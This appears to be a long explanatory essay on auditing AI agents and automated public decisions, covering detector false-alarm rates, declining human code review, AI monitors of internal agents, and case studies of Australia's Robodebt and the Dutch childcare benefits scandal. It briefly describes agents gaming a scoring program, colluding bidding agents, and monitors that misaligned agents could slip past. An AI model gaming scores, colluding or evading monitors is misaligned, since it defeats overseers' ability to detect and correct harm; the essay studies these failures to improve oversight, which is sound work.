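An investigator can ask a clerk what he knew on 3 April, compare his answer with emails and colleagues' recollections, and then question him further. She can put the same questions to an AI agent, but a fresh run of the model has no memory of the decision. It can only read the log and write a plausible explanation, much as she could herself.

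The investigator also understands that clerks want to please their managers, avoid trouble and go home on time, and that some of them dislike certain kinds of claimant. These motives help her decide where to look. Her experience of offices would not lead her to suspect that an agent was adding chocolate to recipes because it believed that a scoring program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

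She can run a counterfactual test on this decision by the agent, which she could never do with the clerk. The agent refused the claim in 12 per cent of 400 runs. If she removes the instruction about the backlog, runs the claim another 400 times, and the refusal rate falls to 2 per cent, she has good evidence that the instruction contributed to refusals, even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it. This is the hint test in reverse, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

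With this test, she can check only the explanations that occur to her, and, like the earlier reruns, it can't establish what happened on 3 April. It also can't show whether the agent intended anything. That may not matter much for a compliance audit, since the office has to reopen the claim either way. If she wants to know whether anyone meant to deny people their money, she can question the manager who wrote the instruction.

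## Can anyone review the records at the scale AI systems work?

The ombudsman needed a full log, hundreds of reruns and an interview with a manager to explain a single refusal. She can do that for one claimant who complains, but not for every decision. Sceptics argue that AI systems produce far more records than anyone could review, and that better logging only adds more.

Suppose a government's AI agents take 10 million actions a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, or 100 a day. If an auditor reads a random sample of 1,000 actions, the chance that it contains at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.99999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, she would have to read about 300,000.

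She could instead use a detector, a program that reads every record and flags the suspicious ones. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Each day it raises 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is:

*h × d ÷ [h × d + (1 − h) × f]*

Here *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* is the share of harmful actions the detector catches, and *f* is its false-positive rate. The table gives results for three false-positive rates, assuming a person takes five minutes to check an alarm and works eight hours a day.

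| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1,040 |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 100 | about 105 |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 11 | about 12 |

When harm is this rare, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every case. A detector that catches 80 per cent of harmful actions with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent would be much more useful than one that catches all of them with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. At the error rate Nian and colleagues measured for their logging gateway, Aegis, a detector here would raise about 120,000 false alarms a day.

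If the detector also scores how suspicious each action looks, and harmful actions tend to score high, a small team of reviewers could find many of them by checking the highest-scoring alarms first. The team would still miss harmful actions that look ordinary.

### How much is there to read?

Some companies already work at roughly this scale. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on the AI agents that do its internal research and engineering. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 of these agents were running at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 30 million a day.

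Large human organisations also produce more records than anyone reads. If 1,000 officials each write 30 emails a day, they write about 7 million a year. Investigators usually start with a suspicion and search for particular names and dates, so a large archive is mostly a help once people know that something went wrong. The Robodebt inquiry, for instance, received far more documents than one person could read, and the evaluation organisation METR counted over 70,000 messages and files between agents when it investigated the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

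Wrongdoing that nobody suspects is harder to detect. A clerk has at least read their own file, but possibly no human has read an AI agent's log.

### What happens to human reviewers

Software companies offer some of the best evidence on whether people can review AI output at scale, because they record who reviewed each piece of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited use of AI tools, and by the end of the study period AI was writing about 90 per cent of the changes.

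The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

For every 100 changes in early 2025, people reviewed roughly 89 and skipped 11. By the end there were 310 changes, of which people reviewed about 211 and skipped 99. Reviewers were checking more than twice as many changes, but the number that no person had checked was about nine times as high.

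Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to criticise, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

The study found no sudden drop in quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and incidents. The review figures also come from one company with no comparison group, so AI may not have caused all of the change in those figures.

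Reviewers who have enough time may still defer to the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. All the radiologists could check the suggestions against the images. The least experienced still rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

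Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, that they routinely miss critical ones, and that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres suffer burnout. Reviewing an AI agent's decisions could be harder, because it takes expertise in the subject as well as skill at sorting alerts. If a bank's agent rejects a customer, for example, the reviewer has to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

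People who use coding agents also check fewer individual actions as they gain experience. *The State of AI Agents in 2026*, by the software vendor ScoutOS, summarises Anthropic's study of its own coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they may be supervising differently rather than less. Interrupting the agent works best for problems that are visible while it runs, and Anthropic found that the longest runs are getting longer. The longest 0.1 per cent lasted at least 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn.

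### When every log is in order

Even someone who read every log might miss harm that arises from how agents interact. Suppose the benefits office divides each claim between two agents. The first collects the documents and accepts a payslip if it is less than 30 days old. The second calculates the payment and must not use a payslip more than 30 days old. If the second agent has a 35-day backlog, every payslip is out of date by the time that agent reaches the claim. It sends the claim back, the first agent asks for a new payslip, and the claim rejoins the queue, so nobody gets paid.

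Each agent followed its instructions, and both logs are accurate. The office hasn't refused anyone, so the ombudsman wouldn't find the problem by reviewing refusals. She would have to follow a claim through both logs or ask how many claims the office had paid.

Two departments of clerks could create the same loop. But a clerk who sees the same name for the third time may ask a colleague about it, while an agent that handles each task afresh may not remember the earlier rounds.

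*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. Miscoordination happens when agents have compatible goals but work badly together, as in the payslip loop. Conflict happens when their goals differ, for example if two agencies' agents keep sending expensive claimants to each other to protect their budgets. Collusion is cooperation that harms others. For instance, rival companies' bidding agents might learn to keep prices high in public tenders without ever exchanging a message, so each company's log would contain only ordinary bids.

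Feedback can also cause harm when no single decision is clearly wrong. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that uses one AI platform to coordinate traffic, energy, budgets and policing. The platform sends more patrols to areas with more recorded incidents, the patrols record more incidents there, and the platform then sends even more patrols. This worsens existing inequalities in the city. Santoro argues that a person who reviews the decisions one by one comes in too late, because the important choices were about the platform's goals.

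### Which agent caused the failure?

When a group of agents fails because one of them made a mistake, an auditor needs to find out which one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how well AI tools can do this. They collected 220 failed attempts at tasks such as answering difficult questions and fixing software. Most came from groups of agents, and the rest from a single agent with separate parts for planning and using tools. Human experts marked which agent or part caused each failure and at which step.

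With complete logs, the best method that didn't involve rerunning the system identified the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. Letting the tool rerun parts of the task raised accuracy only slightly, to 66.7 per cent for agents and 33.3 per cent for steps. Having the inputs and system description therefore improved accuracy more than being able to rerun the task.

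The tools also had the correct answer to the task, which an auditor might lack. Without it, accuracy fell to 59 per cent for agents and 26 per cent for steps. Newer models may do better, but *DCFA* (September 2026) reports that existing methods still often give shallow explanations and get worse as logs get longer.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as responsibility. The experts disagreed about some cases until they discussed them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive error, which is roughly the first mistake whose correction would have led to success. If one agent invents a fact and a second fails to check it, the first agent is responsible by this definition. Chen and colleagues would blame the second if checking was its job, because the group could still have recovered until then. An ombudsman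 would probably want to know about both errors.

None of these definitions fits the payslip loop well. Changing either agent's rule or clearing the backlog would have fixed it, but neither agent made a mistake.

### Software that reads the logs

One way to handle the volume is to have AI systems read the logs, as Anthropic already does. One monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked about 1 decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. Another monitor reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. According to Mint, about 50 of these reach a person each week.

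That is 1 in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that individual agents rarely misbehave. If so, nearly all the rest may be false alarms, but an outsider can't tell whether the automated filters are discarding false alarms or real misconduct.

A random sample of the records the monitor didn't flag would probably not include the harmful actions it missed. In the earlier example, the detector misses one harmful action a day among about 9.9 million unflagged ones. Developers therefore test monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of an agent doing something harmful.

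GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains why the published results aren't enough to judge these monitoring systems. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks, but not how many of them pass the later filters and reach a person. A monitor could flag 99 of 100 attacks and the filters could still discard most of them. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of attacks that reach human reviewers, the share that those reviewers then escalate, and the time this takes. The results will be of little use unless the synthetic attacks resemble what a misaligned agent would do.

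Some evidence suggests that automated reviewers catch faults that people miss. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which also uses AI review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a retrospective analysis that found AI review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website claude.ai. Those bugs had already got past the company's earlier checks, so catching a third would be a real gain. But AI review would still have missed the other two thirds, and the estimate, which is Anthropic's own, doesn't count false alarms.

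The cost of reviewing records at this scale seems manageable. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's filters for policy violations once added 23 per cent to the cost of running a model. Running a cheap check on all traffic, and expensive analysis only on what it flags, reduced this to about 1 per cent.

Two-stage checks like this can also reduce false alarms. In the example with 100,000 false alarms a day, suppose a second detector with the same error rates checks every alarm. If its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it will pass on about 98 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If it is the same model with the same instructions, it may repeat most of the first detector's mistakes and remove few of the false alarms.

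A monitor can also make the same mistake as the agent whose log it reads. Suppose the benefits agent and its monitor run on the same language model, which tends to mistakenly count deadlines from the date on a letter. The agent will count from that date, and the monitor will read the log and judge the refusal correct.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers indirect evidence of how alike AI readers can be. It compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two humans and 5.1 per cent for a human and an AI. This suggests that a second AI reviewer adds less that is new than a person would, although some agreement is expected, since two good reviewers should both notice a serious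 error. The AI reviewers were still useful, as 81.8 per cent of the points that only they raised were correct.

An auditor could use a monitor from a different developer and have people read some of the records. The auditor might still be at a disadvantage if the agents improve faster than the monitors, because a more capable model can be harder to monitor, as GPT-6 Astra was.

### Counting instead of reading

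Some faults are easier to find by counting than by reading logs. Someone could read thousands of log entries and miss the payslip loop, but a weekly count of payments would expose it at once. Counting would also expose many of the interactions that can't be seen in individual logs.

The 28-day fault would also stand out. Suppose the office normally refuses 10 per cent of its 100,000 claims a year, and the new software wrongly refuses another 3,000, raising the rate to 13 per cent. With this many claims, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain a rise of 3 points. The auditor could then group the refusals by how many days the claimants took to reply, and see them jump a few days before the legal deadline.

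If the fault affects only 100 claims, the overall refusal rate rises by 0.1 percentage points and nobody would notice. The fault might be obvious in a smaller group, such as a district with 500 claims, where refusals would rise from about 50 to 150 if all 100 affected claims were there. But the auditor has to choose the right group, and if she checks 10,000 groups with the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 500 will raise false alarms because they look unusual by chance. She still has far fewer alarms to check than when she reads individual actions.

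Counts also show only what people choose to count. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official measure was the number of completed changes, which captured the extra output but not the loss of human review. Averages also won't reveal a single incident in which an agent copies a confidential database to an outsider.

### Limiting what agents can do

Letting agents do fewer things that could cause harm also reduces how much reviewers have to read. Suppose the office can be sure that 95 per cent of the 10 million daily actions are harmless because they only look up public information. The detector then has to check only the other 500,000. With a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, it raises 99 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so about two in three alarms are true.

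Agents are gaining more power to act. Srikumar and Nguyen report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the tools agents use. They argue that limits alone aren't enough, because the people who set them have to predict what could go wrong. In the payslip loop, both agents stayed within their limits. Santoro wants governments to limit what a system may aim for as well as what it may do, for example by requiring it to balance efficiency against fairness between neighbourhoods. This might prevent the spiral of police patrols if someone foresaw it.

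Where limits aren't enough, Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that organisations monitor most heavily where the stakes are highest. An agent that summarises meetings needs less attention than one that checks loan applications. They point to cybersecurity, where companies cut costs by recording only a sample of network traffic, such as 1 packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate can reveal a flood of traffic, but it is a poor way to find rare harm. If there were 100 harmful actions a day, a sample of 1 in 1,000 would include a harmful action about once every ten days.

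For some public services, people could still check every high-stakes decision. If the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims a year, or 40 each working day, two people spending 15 minutes on each could review them all before the letters go out. Fifty clerks once did the whole job. The two reviewers would need the full file instead of the agent's summary, and they would have to be willing to overrule the software when it was wrong, which most of the radiologists were not.

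## What did Robodebt show about auditing an automated scheme?

The Australian government ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, and raised a debt if the two didn't match. The method was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry of the highest form in Australia, made 57 recommendations in its *Report* (2023). According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion.

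Two departments shared responsibility. Human Services paid the benefits and designed the scheme, while Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law.

### A rule that anyone with the files could check

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's figures usually covered a longer period, often a whole year. If a recipient didn't explain a mismatch, or confirmed the annual figure, the software spread the income evenly over that period, a method called income averaging.

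Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in 10 fortnights of work, during which she claims no benefits. She then loses her job and spends the other 16 fortnights of the year on benefits, earning nothing, and declares all this correctly. The software divides A$13,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$500 in every fortnight. To keep the numbers simple, suppose recipients can earn A$100 a fortnight freely and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Her debt is then:

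*16 × 0.5 × (500 − 100) = A$3,200*

She owes nothing. The department could also add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$3,520.

Averaging annual income across fortnights gives the right figure for someone who earns the same amount, such as A$500, every fortnight. Officials had therefore used it occasionally before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady.

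The scheme used no machine learning. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the government considered using AI, but its scientific advisers warned that the data might not be good enough. The government chose fixed rules instead, and the Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid". Anyone who had a recipient's payslips and benefit record could recalculate the debt by hand.

In 2014, before the scheme began, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out manually, and the two differed in just over 95 per cent of cases. This figure comes from a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The averaging method had therefore already failed the most useful test an auditor could have asked for.

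The software had other faults that were harder to predict. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice if an employer's name was written in two different ways.

### From 20,000 files a year to 20,000 letters a week

Human Services had matched its records with tax data for years, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate.

| | Before Robodebt | Online phase, from September 2016 |
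|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for the highest risk | About 20,000 letters a week |
| Use of tax data | A reason to look at the file | Enough to raise a debt if the recipient gave no other evidence |
| Who had to find the evidence | A compliance officer, who could require payslips from employers | The recipient |
| Period covered | Reviews each year | Several past years at once |

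The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments. Checking them would have taken about 43 years at the old rate, compared with about 43 weeks at 20,000 a week.

Much of this speed came from making recipients do the checking. They had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would respond online. In pilots, about 60 per cent of recipients didn't respond. Many had moved, or no longer checked the online account the department wrote to.

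By 27 January 2017, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people in the online phase, or 76 per cent of those subject to it. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that no person was meaningfully involved in calculating debts in this phase.

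### What the lawyers knew in 2014

In October 2014, officials from Human Services described the idea to Social Services at informal meetings where nobody took minutes. Social Services asked its lawyers, who advised that debts based on averaging might not be lawful. In January 2015, a colleague strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, against the proposal.

Human Services kept averaging but stopped mentioning it. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, removed references to averaging and to any need for new legislation from a draft briefing. Social Services objected, and the version that its minister, Scott Morrison, signed on 20 February said that the law would have to change. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor legal risk, and stated that income would be assessed the same way as before.

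The lawyers had found the fault before the scheme sent any letters. An auditor who later read only the cabinet paper would have seen nothing wrong, because the evidence was in the earlier drafts and the emails between the departments.

### The staff who objected

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts a manual programme as the first version of Robodebt. From July 2015, while the department was building the online system, compliance officers applied the new approach themselves.

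Colleen Taylor, one of these officers, saw that the process didn't give staff the information they needed to investigate a mismatch properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then more senior managers.

In January 2017 the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, emailed staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote back that Campbell was "being misled". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists among its exhibits an email titled "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary", which appears to be Taylor's. According to The Canberra Times, senior officials met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced nothing would change.

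The earlier calculation for the benefits office gave the chance that at least one of fifty clerks would report an unlawful order. In Robodebt someone did report it repeatedly, but only to people inside the department, who carried on with the scheme. The Department of Social Services page *Robodebt hero awarded King’s Birthday honour* quotes the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes: "The shame is that people of her calibre were not listened to."

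Taylor had noticed the problem while staff were still working on the files. The online version was meant to remove staff from most cases, so if the department had started with it, fewer people could have noticed the problem.

Automation also gave one insider unusual power to limit the damage. An official, Collins, told the inquiry that in December 2016 she had authorised staff to switch off the automatic debts for people who didn't reply, and that they stayed off until late 2017. The Canberra Times reports that she told her superior only in March, and that the superior was furious. If hundreds of compliance officers had been applying the rule themselves, Collins could hardly have stopped them without her superiors noticing.

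### Complaints and the press

The online system began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By December, newspapers and social media were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard about the debts from debt collectors. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, told the human services minister that averaging was producing inaccurate debts and that people were struggling to get records from years earlier.

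Outsiders had therefore identified the central fault within about three months. The minister, Alan Tudge, made the system easier to use and required a manual step before averaging, but he didn't reconsider averaging itself. He also gave the media information about recipients who had complained, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power. By July 2017 he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor.

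The tax office also objected. In 2017 one of its directors asked Human Services to "cease and desist" from using tax office data until Human Services gave assurances about how the data were being used. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reports that Human Services insisted on continuing.

### The audit that passed the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into Robodebt in early 2017. He examined its legality and its technical problems, and could have ended the scheme.

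Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that officials could use averaging as a "last resort" but cited no legislation or court decision. The department sent the Ombudsman this opinion but not the one from 2014. When he asked for earlier advice, senior officials supplied the 2014 opinion and told him that Human Services had since changed the plan to let recipients correct the figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always let them do so.

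The Ombudsman doubted the explanation and asked questions, but he did not publicly challenge the scheme's legality. In his April 2017 report, he criticised many technical problems but wrote that the scheme's business rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements" and produced accurate debts from the available information.

The Ombudsman's staff examined the software's rules, but they also needed a standard to judge those rules against. They largely accepted the departments' account of what the law required, and by that standard the software was working correctly. Testing another 10,000 debts against the same standard would have given the same answer. Comparing a few debts with payslips would have been more useful.

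The report helped to protect the scheme. For more than two years, ministers and officials cited it to journalists, academics and a Senate committee as proof that averaging was legal. The Ombudsman raised the question of its legality again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him not to mention it in a 2019 follow-up report.

### The tribunal and the courts

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, but to do so they had to understand what had happened, which was almost impossible from the department's documents. Some managed it, and several tribunal members cancelled debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned.

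Human Services corrected each case and kept using averaging for everyone else, rather than appealing against these decisions or changing the rule. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, which prevented other recipients from citing them and journalists from counting them.

In 2018 a tribunal member relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal, who had argued that averaging was unlawful. The decision prompted Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. In August the firm advised in a draft opinion that the law didn't permit averaging. The department never had the opinion finalised and didn't act on it.

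Two court cases ended the practice. In the first, a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. Government lawyers advised Human Services in March that averaging could not establish the debt. The department chose to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping that this would end the case, instead of defending averaging in court.

The government also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, who advised in September that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. In November 2019 it settled the second case, *Amato*, and accepted a court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

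The courts succeeded where the tribunal had failed because they could make a public declaration about the method. But they could do so only if individual recipients were willing to sue the government, and the department had been ready to cancel a debt to avoid a ruling.

Recipients began a class action on the day of the announcement. The government settled it a year later, on the day the trial was due to start. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the recipients' lawyers sought more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

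### What it took to audit the people

The Royal Commission began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. The government gave it more than 958,000 documents. The commission heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours and received over 10,000 exhibits.

Even so, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme says it had to quote emails and briefings at length because direct evidence of what had happened was "so lacking". Officials had met without minutes and left legal advice in draft. Human Services paid the accounting firm PwC for a critical report but never took delivery of it. One brief on the results of the pilots was meant for Campbell but, according to an email, would not go to her. The inquiry couldn't establish whether someone had told her the results in person or nobody had wanted to give her bad news.

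Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would make such conduct easier to trace. The Commission wanted standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and publication of tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions. It also wanted the Ombudsman to log his communications with departments during an investigation.

Two recommendations directly concern automated decisions. Under Recommendation 17.1, the government should consider a consistent legal framework for them. People should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. Under Recommendation 17.2, the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including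 their technical quality and fairness.

### Two inquiries, two sets of conclusions

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in the federal public sector. In April 2024 the agency decided not to investigate. Its inspector found that the agency's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and an independent reviewer then decided that an investigation should proceed.

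The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Campbell and Morrison.

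The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators had used their powers to obtain key admissions from witnesses, which helped them find out what had happened, but Australian law does not allow prosecutors to use those admissions in a criminal trial.

These conclusions differ from the Royal Commission's. The Commission had found that Withnell deliberately misled the cabinet, not just another department. It also found that Campbell knew the cabinet proposal was misleading, and that she later stopped staff from getting legal advice that might have exposed the scheme to the Ombudsman. It concluded that Morrison allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question, and raised the possibility that he did so dishonestly.

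The two bodies applied different legal tests, so they could have agreed on much of what happened and still reached different conclusions. The later investigation also held its own private hearings with 39 witnesses, including the six. But it had much the same documents as the earlier body, because most of the new material it obtained from the departments duplicated what it already had. It asked PwC for any record of an instruction not to finish PwC's report, and none of the eight documents PwC produced contained such an instruction.

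Two auditors who recalculate the woman's debt in the earlier example from her payslips will both find that she owes nothing. But two inquiries with powers to compel evidence read many of the same emails and reached different conclusions about four of the six people. This is partly because it is harder to establish what someone intended than what they earned. SBS reports that the public service's separate disciplinary process found breaches of the code of conduct by Campbell, her successor and ten officials it didn't name.

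### What Australia has changed

The National Anti-Corruption Commission says agencies have implemented the recommendations about the budget process and about how they respond to the Ombudsman. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes a proposal to let the Ombudsman's investigators access agencies' computer systems, including remotely.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which advises officials preparing new laws, says a system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision. It also warns that automation can produce many inaccurate decisions quickly.

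Progress on the two main recommendations about automation has been slower. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government committed only to considering an audit body. The government consulted on a legal framework in 2024 and early 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that in July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework's development.

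On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the bill would implement both recommendations by requiring agencies to assess risks before automating important decisions and to explain those decisions to the people affected. Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards. As of late November, OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which tracks the bill, showed no progress since its introduction.

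Australia also plans a new AI regulator. Infostart's *Megalakul az AI-hatóság, de kell a „társadalom támogatása” is az úttörő országban* (2026) reports that the new rules are likely to include independent evaluation of the most advanced models and a duty to report risks. Neither measure would obviously catch a scheme like Robodebt, which relied only on division and a rule about who had to prove whether a debt was owed.

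A related fault has appeared in the Targeted Compliance Framework, another Australian welfare system, which suspends or cancels unemployment payments when people miss appointments or other obligations. In 2022 parliament gave officials discretion not to cancel a payment, but the automated process didn't change to reflect this. The Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that 964 people had lost their payments as a result.

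The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the same system for the government that year and found that officials couldn't properly trace the system's rules back to the legislation. Deloitte then had to correct its report and repay part of its fee. It had used a language model in preparing the report, which contained invented references and a made-up quotation from the *Amato* case. The government said the corrections didn't affect the main findings.

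In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, the professor whose article helped expose averaging, assesses the reforms. He thinks they protect individual rights better than before and may help with systemic harm, though this is untested. But he argues that they do little about the deeper causes. The New Daily (2026) published a more specific complaint, that people who review the decisions of some newer tools can only order the system to decide again. By contrast, the Robodebt tribunal could cancel a debt.

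### Was the software or the department to blame?

Robodebt's software was arguably easier to audit than its officials, but only for someone who had the files and the right legal standard. The department's 2014 comparison produced a clear result about averaging, while years of inquiries have not settled what several officials knew. Recipients, however, received a notice that showed no calculation, and the Ombudsman approved the rules after the departments misled him about the law.

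On the opposite reading, automation let one unlawful rule reach hundreds of thousands of people before any check worked. If Human Services had kept to 20,000 files a year, it could have raised fewer than 90,000 debts between July 2015 and November 2019. The online phase passed that number within its first few months.

Automation does not explain why the scheme lasted so long. The lawyers had objected before it started, and the public knew about the problem by January 2017. Compliance officers applied the approach by hand in the first year, so a human office could have done the same thing on a smaller scale. The scale may even have helped to expose the scheme, because a few thousand wrong debts a year across the country might never have made front-page news.

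Better logs would have made little difference, because the main dispute was about the law. Publishing the averaging rule, the results of the 2014 comparison and the tribunal's decisions would probably have helped more. Any welfare lawyer could then have shown what was wrong without access to the software.

Because the rule was simple, the lawyers in *Amato* could tell a court exactly how the department had calculated the debt. If a trained model had estimated each person's income instead, they would first have had to find out how it reached its estimates.

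## What did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show?

Robodebt ran on a fixed rule, but the Dutch tax office also used a trained scoring model to choose which parents to check. The evidence suggests that a harsh reading of the law and officials' investigations of parents in groups did more harm than the model, though accounts of the scandal often focus on the model.

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state pays up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for people on low incomes and a third for people on high incomes. Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax office, pays the money in advance and works out the correct amount later, so even honest parents may have to pay some of it back.

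About 69,000 people had asked the government to recognise them as victims, and it had recognised more than 43,000, according to the latest official count in Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a March government announcement.

### All or nothing

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 per cent, or €13,500. She should pay the other €1,500, but pays only €1,200. If the tax office based her benefit on the €14,700 that the childcare provider received, she would be entitled to €13,230 and would have to repay €270. Instead, the tax office could decide that she had no right to any benefit that year and reclaim all €13,500.

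According to Amnesty International, a late payment or a missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. Parents on low incomes had to repay the most because they had received the most. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the tax office also assumed, without checking, that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so she couldn't repay in instalments.

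The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the tax office could reclaim a proportionate amount. Before then, an auditor who compared the recoveries with the case law would have found many of them correct, much as the Australian Ombudsman approved Robodebt's rules.

### Investigating parents in groups

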